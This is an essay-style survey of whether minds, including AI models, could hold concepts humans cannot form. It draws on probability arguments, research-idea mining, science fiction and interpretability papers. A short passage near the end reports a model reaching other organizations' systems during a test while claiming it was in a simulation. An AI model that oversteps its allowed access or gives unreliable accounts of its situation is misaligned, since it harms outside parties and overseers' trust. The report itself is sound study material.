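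A made-up example shows what this reply can achieve. Suppose someone starts out 40% confident that people can represent everything, 30% confident that there are ineffable facts which people would often run into, and 30% confident in the sub-algebra hypothesis. Suppose also that people would have only a 10% chance of having noticed no ineffable facts so far under the second view, but would certainly have noticed none under the other two. The total probability of noticing none is then 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.73. After learning that people have noticed none, this person should be about 55% confident that people can represent everything (0.40/0.73), 4% confident in the second view and 41% confident in the sub-algebra hypothesis.

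The sub-algebra hypothesis has gained support, but only relative to the view that people would often run into ineffable facts. It has gained none relative to the view that people can represent everything, and overall confidence that ineffable facts exist has fallen from 60% to 45%. The case for such facts, and therefore for the hypothesis, depends on the strength of Hofweber's other arguments.

The sub-algebra hypothesis does imply, however, that no machine will ever need a concept humans cannot form to explain something that people can describe, though it might use one as a shortcut. Suppose engineers found that flurg parts crack because they are flurg, and that nobody could ever grasp what being flurg consists in. People could then state that the parts crack but not why. This would be evidence against the hypothesis, although it would also be evidence that ineffable facts exist.

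It would be hard to establish that such a failure was permanent. Raleigh, in *What can We Know about Unanswerable Questions?*, discusses an idea from the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Nicholas Rescher that nobody can identify a specific scientific question that will never be answered. Logic also limits what people can know about their own ignorance. Kit Fine argues in *Ignorance of ignorance* (2018) that, on quite plausible assumptions, nobody can know that they are ignorant of their own ignorance. A simpler result can be shown with an example. Suppose Anna knows both that she is ignorant of some matter and that she is unaware of her ignorance. Knowing the first makes her aware of her ignorance, which contradicts the second. Anna can still know that she has blind spots of this kind, but she cannot identify a specific one.

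### Finding the questions that people overlook

Other people can point out Anna's blind spots to her, and the method in *The Alien Space of Science* might reveal the blind spots of a whole field. Artiles and colleagues tried it on 16,068 papers about large language models. They used a language model to summarize each paper's methods as short statements, then grouped similar statements from different papers into 273 recurring ideas. They counted any combination of three ideas as a research direction, which gives 3,353,896 possible directions.

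Of the method's two models, one learned which ideas appear together in a paper, and its predictions give each combination a score for *coherence*. The other learned which ideas tend to belong to the same researcher's work. It counts a combination as *available* if it lies close to the work of a whole group of researchers, so that one person who publishes on everything does not make every combination available. The final score is

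F = (1 − β)C + βU

where C is coherence, U is unavailability, and both are on a common scale. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much unavailability counts.

To test the scores, the researchers rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and ranked all 1,143,135 combinations of the 191 ideas it found. They then checked how many of the 2,424 combinations in the 2025 papers were among the top 10,000. With β = 0, the system found 762, while random choice would have found about 21. But earlier papers had already used most of these combinations, and only 29 were new. With β = 0.4, the system found only 453, but 40 were new, about three times as many as chance would give. Giving weight to unavailability also moved some of the 2025 combinations up the ranking. The combination in *Judge Decoding*, a paper on making language models produce text faster, rose from 1,489th place at β =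 0 to first at β = 0.5.

With β = 0.9, the system found none of the combinations that appeared in 2025. Perhaps the combinations it chose were worthless, or perhaps nobody thought of them, which is what the method aims for. Somebody thought of every combination that did appear, so this test cannot properly measure whether the method finds ideas that nobody would have had. Researchers can still test the neglected ideas directly by trying them, which they cannot do with ineffable facts.

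A low availability score can also mean that researchers know about a direction but have not pursued it, perhaps because they consider it dangerous or have no means of making progress. Wilholt describes how physicists lost interest in the photovoltaic effect about two years after Edmond Becquerel discovered it in 1839, although none of them could explain it.

The method also works within a closed system. It can combine its 273 ideas in millions of ways, but combining them never adds a new idea to the list. If it had existed in the Middle Ages and used only the ideas in Aristotelian texts, it might have suggested Galileo's question about joined bodies, but not the question about the force on the planets.

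### Whether AI systems ask new questions

AI's best-known results in mathematics answer questions people had already asked. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The Jacobian conjecture, another of these problems, had been open for decades. These results are strong evidence that AI systems can answer hard questions, but people chose the problems, so we learn little about whether the systems can find good ones.

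In an article that Nautilus republished in late 2026, a mathematician with 45 years' experience doubts that AI systems can ask such questions. The mathematician gives the example of *compressed sensing*, the mathematics that lets MRI scanners make an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. The mathematician believes current AI might have helped people invent it faster but would not have known to ask the right questions.

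A small example shows why the question was easy to miss. Suppose a row of 100 numbers contains 99 zeros and one other number. Someone can find that number and its position with two measurements, the sum of the row and the sum after multiplying each number by its position. If the row has a 5 in position 37, the sums are 5 and 185, and 185 ÷ 5 = 37. Anyone who assumed that 100 unknown numbers always require 100 measurements would have thought that "How can we do it with two?" had no answer, much as Newton thought a question about light waves had none. Real images are more complicated, but they contain regularities that make many measurements unnecessary.

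Artiles and colleagues are more optimistic about what AI could do, but they agree that ordinary language models tend to return to familiar ideas. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, the full list of 273 ideas and asked each for 300 novel and feasible combinations. Claude's combinations amounted to only about 57 distinct ideas when it produced them in separate conversations, and 198 when it produced them all together and could see its earlier choices. Their own method, with β = 0.7, produced 225.

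Random choice scored 250, so variety alone is easy to achieve. The researchers had Claude write up combinations from each method as short proposals, then asked ten people with postgraduate degrees to rate ten proposals per method. Their own method and Claude both averaged 4.03, compared with 3.75 for random choice and 3.68 for Gemini. Ten proposals per method are too few for these differences to mean much. The high score for random choice suggests that a good language model can make almost any three ideas sound like a research question, so a convincing proposal is weak evidence that the question is worth pursuing.

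The researchers then had an AI system refine each of these proposals, run experiments and write a report. Only two of Claude's ten original proposals were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, but eight of the ten final reports were. None of the reports from the researchers' own method were about interpretability. At least in this small trial, the AI system often replaced the original question with a more fashionable one.

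None of this shows whether an AI system could have thought of compressed sensing. Today's models were trained on texts about it, so asking them now would prove nothing. A fairer test would use a model trained only on texts from before the mid-2000s, and would count how many worthless questions it proposed along with the one that leads to compressed sensing.

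## Thought beyond human reach in fiction

Novelists have long imagined minds that ask better questions than ours and understand the answers. But a writer who invents a mind with concepts that no human could form has only human concepts to describe it with. Writers get around this problem in several ways, each of which assumes something about how a greater mind would differ from a human one.

### Why such minds are hard to write

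In the 1960s Vernor Vinge, who later taught mathematics and computer science, offered the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a character with superhuman intelligence. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*. Campbell had already bought a story from Vinge about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. Vinge recalls in his introduction to that story in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he had meant to follow it with "the important story, the one with a human hero."

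Vinge came to think that the whole genre had this problem. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and wrote that science fiction writers faced "an opaque wall across the future." They had once been able to place incomprehensible beings millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached something unknowable within decades. He told *Reason* magazine that what came after the arrival of such intelligence would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

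In a later version of the essay, Vinge admits that writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them away from the plot. He told *Strange Horizons* that readers can often see where an author has added something to keep a story's background intelligible. He did this himself in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature in our part of the galaxy keep any machine from becoming much cleverer than people, and the godlike minds live further out.

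An older trick is to kill the character. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally consider the first novel about superhuman intelligence, is about a boy, Victor Stott, who dies before he can do much. Chiang points out that the superhumans in Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" and John Taine's *Seeds of Life* also die or revert before they can carry out their plans. In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), the hero discovers other superhumans who have made little difference to the world because they prefer to hide.

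Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's objection silly because he had published stories about space travel long before anyone went to space. We may be unable to imagine being a dog, but we can study its senses to work out what it can perceive, and a writer could treat a superhuman the same way.

But writers could describe a trip to the Moon in 1940 because they already had the concepts of a rocket, the Moon and a trip. The comparison with dogs is better, although it involves a more capable mind describing a less capable one, which is easier than the reverse. The post's examples of believable superhumans include the genetically altered people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, who get ahead because they need less sleep. Campbell was wrong if he meant that nobody could write about such people, who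 have more of something that everyone has, but his objection is much harder to answer for a mind that thinks in different concepts.

### Silence and partial translation

In *Solaris* (1961), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem avoided putting such thoughts into words by making the greater mind an ocean that never speaks. The planet Solaris circles two suns, and by ordinary physics its orbit should be unstable. Scientists conclude that the ocean covering the planet keeps it on course, but cannot work out how. Over generations they fill a library with descriptions of the enormous shapes that rise from the surface and collapse. They sort these shapes into types such as "mimoids" and "symmetriads" and argue about what they are for. After researchers on a station above the ocean fire X-rays at it, each of them finds a visitor on board who seems to come from his own memories. The narrator's visitor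 is a copy of a woman he loved, who killed herself years earlier. He never learns whether the ocean meant her as a gift or an experiment, or whether it had any purpose in making her.

The novel contains two different explanations of this failure, and Lem doesn't decide between them. The narrator remarks that anyone watching a symmetriad sees only a tiny part of it, because millions of changes happen at once, like a listener who can hear only one string in a gigantic orchestra. If that is the only difficulty, the ocean's activity, like the distances between grains of sand, is too much to take in but made of parts that people could follow. Grastrom, a fictional scholar, argues more radically that even the most abstract human science is only a step or two removed from ideas shaped by the human body, so contact with a non-human mind is impossible.

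In *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem doesn't establish that the ocean has concepts. The best evidence that it thinks is its control of the planet's orbit, which people can check without understanding how the ocean does it. But this control doesn't prove that the ocean has concepts, since a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without a concept of heat.

In *Golem XIV* (1973, expanded in 1981), Lem let a superhuman computer speak. The complete English text, in *Imaginary Magnitude*, consists of the computer's lectures, with a foreword and an afterword by fictional scientists. In the story, the United States has spent $276 billion on computers to plan its wars, but the computers lose interest in war and take up philosophy. One of them, Golem XIV, lectures to invited guests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, stops responding to questions after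 nine months of education.

Golem speaks fluently but has to hold back. In its early days at the institute, its remarks would suddenly become too difficult for anyone to follow, which the staff called its "disappearance". The foreword says that most of what it has said is unsuitable for publication, some of it because nobody alive could understand it. When Golem tries to describe how it works, it can say only that it does something between thinking about a thing and creating it. It compares itself to a man explaining his body to an amoeba. The man could say that he was a federation of eight billion amoebas, but this would not be nearly enough to explain it.

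Golem also gives a theory of why minds differ. It asks its audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon. The brain grows more intelligent for a while, then enters a "zone of silence", where it is too large to work in the old way but cannot yet work in a new one. To get through, a mind has to rebuild itself without knowing whether it will emerge stronger or fall apart. Golem has passed one such barrier and Annie has passed another. Golem has chosen to stop where it can still talk to people, less to teach them than because several routes lead upward and taking one would mean giving up the others.

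According to this theory, more of the same kind of thinking is not enough, and minds on different levels may be unable to share their thoughts. Golem supports the theory with Gödel's theorem, which it says reveals islands of mathematical truth that nobody can reach step by step from the mainland. The theorem gives the theory little support, because a truth that one system of arithmetic cannot prove is still a sentence in the ordinary language of arithmetic, and mathematicians can often prove it in a stronger system. A limit on what a given system can prove does not establish a limit on what a mind can think, which is what Golem needs to show.

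The silence in the story is hard to interpret, as Lem seems to have intended. Golem XIV's predecessor, Golem XIII, never left the factory because the engineers diagnosed an irreparable "schizophrenic defect". Golem XIV says that Golem XIII had climbed higher than Golem XIV itself and got stuck. At the end of the book Golem XIV also falls silent, after it and Annie draw unusual amounts of power for nine minutes one night. Years later, the scientist who writes the afterword still does not know whether they went on to a higher level or perished in the attempt. From the outside, a mind whose thoughts cannot be put into human language looks the same as one that is broken or no longer interested. Annie's silence therefore does not count as evidence under Hofweber's incommunicability test, which requires a helper who speaks our language and tries to explain.

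Golem is closer to being such a helper, but the thoughts it manages to explain are human ones. In a comment on the book, Lem writes that he wanted Golem to consider topics slightly beyond the boundary of human thought, and that its opinions are generally exaggerated versions of his own. One of them is that living things are merely amplifiers for the genetic code, an idea he says he published three years before Richard Dawkins wrote about selfish genes. Lem gives only other people's reports of failing to follow the thoughts that supposedly lie beyond the boundary, so readers can't disagree with those thoughts as they can with Golem's claim about genes.

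### Second-hand science

Ted Chiang's story "Catching crumbs from the table", which *Nature* published in 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a future scientific journal. Nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years, because "metahumans" now do the science. These are people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form in the embryo. Metahumans share their results by digital neural transfer, a direct link that ordinary brains cannot use, and journals print translations into human language that puzzle even the most brilliant readers.

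Human scientists have turned to *hermeneutics*, the interpretation of difficult texts. Some try to decipher the translated papers, and experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of decade-old metahuman work on the genetics of tissue matching. Others take metahuman appliances apart, hoping to learn the physics behind them. The most speculative researchers remotely monitor a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert. They use a portable neutrino detector, another metahuman device that none of them understands.

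The editorial defends this work against critics who compare it to studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are already available. It argues that humans and metahumans are not in competition, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. Humans might also see uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let an adult's mind grow gradually to the metahuman level.

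Chiang's picture of greater minds is milder than Lem's. If an experiment can confirm a human reading of a metahuman paper, then people were able to form the concepts in that paper but reached them ten years late. Some of the remaining papers may need concepts that humans lack, or people may be unable to keep up with them. Neither readers nor the scientists in the story can tell which. A person without the neural link is missing a channel of communication, which is not the same as missing a concept. The imagined therapy would not settle the question either, because someone who understood the papers only after acquiring a new kind of brain would not have shown that a human mind could understand them.

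In 4 gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics*, a theoretical physicist finds the story oddly familiar. He looks for formulas for how likely subatomic particles are to collide in different ways. Physicists can reliably but slowly find these formulas using Feynman diagrams, and he searches the results for patterns, hoping to find a shortcut. Sometimes he can prove that a pattern always holds, and sometimes he provisionally assumes it. The slow method already contains every pattern he will ever find, but not in a form he can use, much as the metahumans already know everything the human scientists might discover.

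The comparison makes hermeneutics look like a normal part of science. But physicists know what each part of a Feynman diagram means, so they interpret results from a starting point they understand, which Chiang's scientists don't have.

### Answers that nobody can use

The scientists in Robert Sheckley's "Ask a Foolish Question" (1953) cannot ask valid questions, whereas Chiang's receive answers they cannot read. A vanished race has left behind a machine called Answerer, which knows the nature of everything but can respond only to valid questions. Two human scientists ask it what life is. It replies that the question has no meaning, because what they call life is only part of something larger and cannot be explained separately. They ask whether the universe is expanding, and learn that expansion is the wrong term. Every question they try contains a mistake of this kind, and they leave without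 an answer. The story ends with the remark that "in order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer."

In Belnap and Steel's terms, all the visitors' questions have false presuppositions. Their situation is the reverse of question-answer completeness, in which anyone who can state a question can also state its answer. But the final remark is too strong. Le Verrier could ask why Mercury's orbit turns even though he could not conceive of the correct answer. Even a rejected question can be useful, since a person who hears that "expansion" is the wrong term has learned something and could ask what is wrong with it. A patient teacher would build on this, and the visitors fail partly because Answerer's makers did not design it to teach.

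One of the visitors compares them to a hunter who asks a physicist why he cannot shoot an arrow into the sun. He then decides that the gap is wider, and that they are more like a worm who wants to know why there is so much dirt. The two comparisons differ in kind, because the hunter could learn physics if someone taught him, while the worm could not. Sheckley's plot would work equally well in either case, so the story illustrates a bad question well but gives no reason to think that people are like the worm.

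In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a radio series in 1978, a race of beings builds a computer called Deep Thought to find the answer to the "Ultimate Question of Life, the Universe and Everything". After seven and a half million years, Deep Thought announces that the answer is forty-two. When its listeners protest, it tells them that they have never known what the question is. It then designs a larger computer, the Earth, to find the question, but a demolition crew destroys it five minutes before the program finishes.

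Adams later explained that forty-two was just a joke, but the joke works because people can ask what sounds like a question without knowing what would count as an answer, as the builders did. They also could not work backwards from forty-two to the question, because it is the correct answer to endlessly many questions, including what six times seven is. Chiang's scientists are better off because they can at least test their interpretations against experiments.

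In a later book in the series, *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), a character compelled to tell the whole truth says that nobody can know both the question and the answer in the same universe. Adams describes something close to knowledge that is out of reach in principle, but the obstacle would stop Deep Thought as well as humans and is unrelated to the limits of human minds.

### Private worlds and failed messages

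In Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996), vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and habitats of a wealthy interstellar society. Looking after people takes only a small part of the Minds' attention. For pleasure they retreat into what they call Infinite Fun Space, where they invent universes with different physical laws and explore what happens in them. The narrator insists that ordinary reality is drab compared with these universes and that humans could never appreciate them.

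This device lets a mind be good company while most of its life remains closed to everyone else. Such a mind is like an adult among Nagel's nine-year-olds, who can talk to the children about the weather but not about electromagnetism. Yet the hobby itself is easy to understand. Physicists already work out the consequences of laws that do not hold in our universe, and have shown, for instance, that planets could not keep stable orbits in a space with four dimensions. As Banks describes them, the Minds do the same on a scale that no person could match. They may use concepts that people lack, but the novel contains no example. Banks writes the Minds' messages to each other in English, with jokes and grudges.

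The object that gives the book its title is a black sphere that appears in space and puts the Minds in the human position, because it does things they can neither copy nor explain. They class it as an *Outside Context Problem*, which Banks illustrates with contented islanders who see an iron steamship full of armed men enter their bay. The islanders have never thought of such a ship, but they could learn what it is, and some of their grandchildren might well build one. An Outside Context Problem is therefore something disastrous that its victims had never thought of, though they may have been capable of doing so.

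Hofweber cites John Varley's *The Ophiuchi Hotline* (1977) when discussing knowledge that one kind of mind cannot convey to another. Aliens called the Invaders have taken the Earth for the sake of its whales and dolphins, which they consider properly intelligent. They put humans in a lower class, with animals such as bees and beavers. The surviving humans live on the Moon and other worlds, where they depend on technical information carried by a laser beam from the direction of a distant star. They use what they can of this information, but much of the rest means nothing to them.

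Failure to decipher a message is weak evidence that humans cannot form the ideas in it. For well over a thousand years nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, because they lacked a key. The people who receive the beam may be missing something similar, and its senders are too far away to notice where they are confused. Varley's ranking of species is more unsettling. People know that the Invaders see some great difference between dolphins and humans but cannot tell what it is, much as the engineers in the earlier example know that some parts are flurg without knowing what flurg means.

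### Faster minds and different minds

In his 1993 essay, Vinge drew a distinction that helps sort these stories. A mind with *weak superhumanity* thinks as people do but much faster. One with *strong superhumanity* also differs in some further way, which he found hard to specify. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. He thought many speculations about superhuman intelligence described only the weak kind.

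Most of the fiction depicts minds that think faster or know more than ours, rather than minds with concepts humans cannot form. Norman, the chimpanzee in Vinge's first story, can call up any document in the government's files. When he sees a truck, he cannot help recalling its maintenance manual, and once, when he is looking for a password, a technical report about codes nearly overwhelms him. He has more information than any human being, but he thinks like an excitable child who wants to be an adventurer. In Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), an operation takes Charlie Gordon from cognitive disability to genius, but the change doesn't last. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls his glimpse of genius surprisingly convincing. Keyes could write it because human geniuses exist, and Charlie learns languages and sciences that other people have learned. Judging by what they do on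 the page, Banks's Minds seem to belong with these characters.

*Solaris*, *Golem XIV* and *The Ophiuchi Hotline* at least raise the possibility of concepts different from ours, though Golem can also put thoughts into words up to 400,000 times faster than a person. In one hour it could get through about 45 years of talk. If speed were its only advantage, people could understand any of its conclusions by following the steps slowly, given enough lifetimes. Lem uses the zones of silence to rule this out.

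Speed and new concepts are harder to separate in practice than Vinge's example suggests. A dog gains little from a thousand years because it cannot write anything down or build on what earlier dogs worked out. People can, and in the past thousand years they have acquired the concepts of a gene, a force and an electron. A very fast human mind might therefore form many concepts that nobody else had, but it could teach them to us because it would have started from concepts like ours.

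Chiang's "Story of Your Life" (1998) shows that even a thoroughly foreign way of thinking can be within human reach. A linguist learns the written language of visiting aliens, who experience past and future together, and as she becomes fluent she begins to remember events that have not happened yet. Chiang can tell readers what this is like because they already know what it is to remember the past and need only imagine remembering the future in the same way.

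## How a trained model could form distinctions that people lack

A language model acquires its internal distinctions through training, mostly on text that people wrote. This training pushes the model towards human concepts but does not confine it to them.

### What training rewards

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives mortgage applicants a credit score. It has ten layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 connections between them. Its designers start with millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. Training then adjusts the connection weights to bring the network's scores closer to the assessors'.

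People supply every target in this procedure, but the procedure compares only the network's final output with the target. The designers never specified what the units in the middle should track. When the bank turns down an applicant called Lucie, she asks what a number in the middle of the network, 13,483, means, and the bank replies that it means nothing by itself. If a combination of income, late payments and a taste for French films brings the scores closer to the assessors', training can keep it, even if no assessor ever thought of it.

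Pre-training a language model works in the same way. The model is trained to predict what comes next in the text, and it can keep any internal distinction that makes its predictions more accurate. Text also contains regularities that its authors never noticed. For example, people publish share prices, weather records and protein sequences without understanding everything that produced them. A network that predicts a protein sequence well must have picked up some of the regularities in it.

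Pierucci and colleagues still expect a great deal of overlap with human concepts, because human categories are among the most prominent regularities in human writing and post-training selects behaviour using people's instructions and preferences. But they see no reason why every useful distinction should be one that people already make. Mathematicians have proved that networks of suitable size can approximate a very wide range of functions to any desired accuracy, and these theorems don't require the intermediate steps to make sense to a person. However, the theorems only establish what a network could compute, which leaves open what training will produce.

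Training pushes a model less strongly towards human concepts when it rewards only success at a task. Pierucci and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kottur and colleagues in which cooperating agents developed signals that worked almost perfectly but made little sense to people. In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela found that even agents that started with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only the task. These experiments show that agents can succeed without human language, but not that the agents had concepts people lack, because an unfamiliar code can still express familiar ideas, as a cipher does.

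### From a missing word to a different kind of meaning

In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever ask what it would mean for an AI system to have contents that are not ours. In their first example, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and identifies one crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of this factor. The factor might turn out to be a known parasite, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

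Cappelen and Dever simply assume that no human word or phrase picks out the factor, but the details of their story make this hard to believe. Their system uses linear regression, which multiplies each recorded quantity by a number and adds the results. Anyone could write down that sum, and whoever collected the records already has names for the quantities. A neural network is a better candidate for forming distinctions that people lack because it combines its inputs in far more complicated ways.

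Even if we had no word for the factor, we would know that the missing word was a predicate, because the system sorts things by whether they have a certain property, as our own predicates do. We might learn that property from examples.

The second case lacks this help. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that draws maps and keeps revising its own methods to improve them. It gives up ordinary distances, mixes space, time and politics in a single layout, and uses symbols that have meaning only in relation to one another. At some point people might no longer recognize its output as a map. No part of it would name or describe an object, so nobody could say which word they were missing. The output would resemble one of Eklund's alien languages.

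A system that writes English could have alien contents too. It might print "Lucie is high risk" without meaning what a bank clerk would mean. What it means depends on its *metasemantics*, which is whatever gives its symbols their meaning. On one theory, words get their meaning through chains of earlier uses, like the chain that links our use of "Socrates" to the man. On other theories, meaning comes from speakers' intentions or from conventions, but an AI system may have no intentions and take part in no conventions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what the language model GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied training text, extracts and stores pages, which is not how our own words get their meaning.

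Even if meaning can come from such unfamiliar sources, there are limits on what can produce it. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because in rocks a cluster of quartz crystals in the right place has that meaning. In reply, they compare meanings with recessions. Creatures without money or banks could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but not if they all needed haircuts, because a recession is a kind of economic slowdown. Similarly, whatever gives a system's states their meaning has to let those states do what meanings do, such as help explain the system's behaviour.

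An AI that guided the economy might qualify. Suppose it plays simulated games against other systems, and its outputs represent probabilities over strategies in those games. Reading them this way could help people judge how well the AI does its job, whereas reading the quartz crystals as a weather report doesn't explain anything the rock does.

Cappelen and Dever are fairly hopeful about communicating with such systems. On one view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement translates it exactly, but "I am in pain" serves much the same purpose. People might likewise find human thoughts that serve roughly the same purpose as an alien one. But all these cases are imaginary, and Cappelen and Dever claim only that AI systems *could* have alien contents.

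### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues describe the possibility more formally. Let M contain all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let H contain those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The remainder is

X = M \ H,

which contains everything in M that is not in H. The members of X are the model's xeno-representations. Human concepts that the model does not represent are in none of these sets.

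Suppose one layer of a very small network has ten units, each either on or off. The layer then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A distinction picks out a set of these states. Each state can be in or out of the set, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

The later layers of the network might use only three of these distinctions: whether unit 1 is on, whether units 2 and 3 are both on, and whether more than half of the ten units are on. Then M has three members. If researchers find that the first distinction tracks plural nouns and the second tracks French text, but cannot work out what the third tracks, then H has two members and X has one. The other 10³⁰⁸ or so distinctions are not in X, because the network never uses them.

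Most of the possible distinctions, like most of Yampolskiy's strings of digits, have no short description. An alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one distinction in 10¹⁰⁸ can have a description that short. But training keeps distinctions that help with prediction, which a random division of the states would almost never do.

A panel of ten light switches also has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions, but it has no concepts. The count therefore shows that distinctions people lack are possible, but it is not evidence that any model has one.

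Someone could describe any distinction in this example by listing the 1,024 states and writing "yes" or "no" beside each. Pierucci and colleagues get distinctions with no finite description only by treating the set of states as infinite, which lets them use Cantor's argument. A real network has finitely many states, so a complete list would be possible in principle, though far too long for anyone to write.

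### What would count as a real case

Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same internal pattern again across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing the pattern changes what the model computes or does.
- The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of what the pattern represents, even though the pattern itself is stable.

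To test the second, researchers set the pattern to a chosen value and watch what follows. If Z is the strength of the pattern and Y is some measurable result, such as whether the model refuses a request, they look for a case where

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Here "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves. The inequality means that raising the strength by δ changes the probability of the result. Almost any large disturbance will have some effect, so the researchers also make random changes of the same size for comparison. If they found the pattern by searching through many possibilities, they need to test it again on new data.

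The third criterion is harder to apply because it depends on who is interpreting the network. If someone had given physicists in 1700 a network that tracked electrons, the pattern would have passed all three tests, even though physicists learned the concept two centuries later. So X can contain distinctions that nobody has thought of yet, distinctions too complicated to take in, and any that a human mind could never represent. Pierucci and colleagues accept that people may come to understand some candidates, and they do not try to show that any are permanently beyond us.

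They report no confirmed case, and their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One, the "echoid", makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a particular spelling feature. They say that people could describe this completely, which would seem to put it in H by their own definition. Another example concerns the point halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which are lists of numbers. Any two such lists of the same length have a midpoint, so this one matters only if the model uses it for something.

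Pierucci and colleagues also discuss a real incident in which the AI model Claude Mythos 5 reached other organizations' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues use the incident to show that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its internal state, but they say it is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

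### Reasons to expect few alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that general intelligences based on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They develop this into a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools, while the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to intelligences within some class of explanatory complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

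They argue only that interpretability research needs the principle, since researchers could hardly explain a model if most of its concepts made no sense to them. That gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but it is not evidence for it.

Their account of learning does suggest an argument similar to the reply to Yampolskiy: a network that handles new cases well has found some regularity, and a regularity allows a shorter description. But the description of a distinction may be short only for a system that already has the right concepts. A mathematician needs only the word "prime", for example, but explaining it to someone who had never heard of multiplication would take much longer.

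A more empirical argument starts from the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that as models become more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical picture of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. If there is one best way to represent the world, perhaps people have converged on it too.

To test for convergence, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each item, they find the ten others that each model represents as most similar, and count how many appear on both lists. If the vision model groups a picture of a spaniel with pictures of other dogs, and the language model groups the spaniel's caption with the captions of those same pictures, the overlap is high. Other, global measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among all the items.

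*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike by chance. A larger model usually represents each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises some global similarity scores even for unrelated data. It also tends to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two ten-layer models have 100 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

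To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. They used these results to set a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. Where the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0.

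Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. The correlation between one global measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the overlap between lists of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but found little evidence that they are converging on a whole picture of the world. They called this weaker claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

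Other researchers disagreed about how far the agreement extends. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models share more of these links. They took this as global agreement about which items are related, though the agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the local result. They also showed that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a global trend. For one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

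The measured agreement between models also depends on the size of the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that in larger collections, of up to 15 million items, a vision model and a language model each find closer matches for a given item but stop agreeing on which item is closest. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the method. Ten neighbours out of 1,000 are the closest 1%, while ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some of their tests. Models therefore seem to agree on broad similarities, but it is less clear that they agree on fine ones, and a distinction that people lack could well be a fine one.

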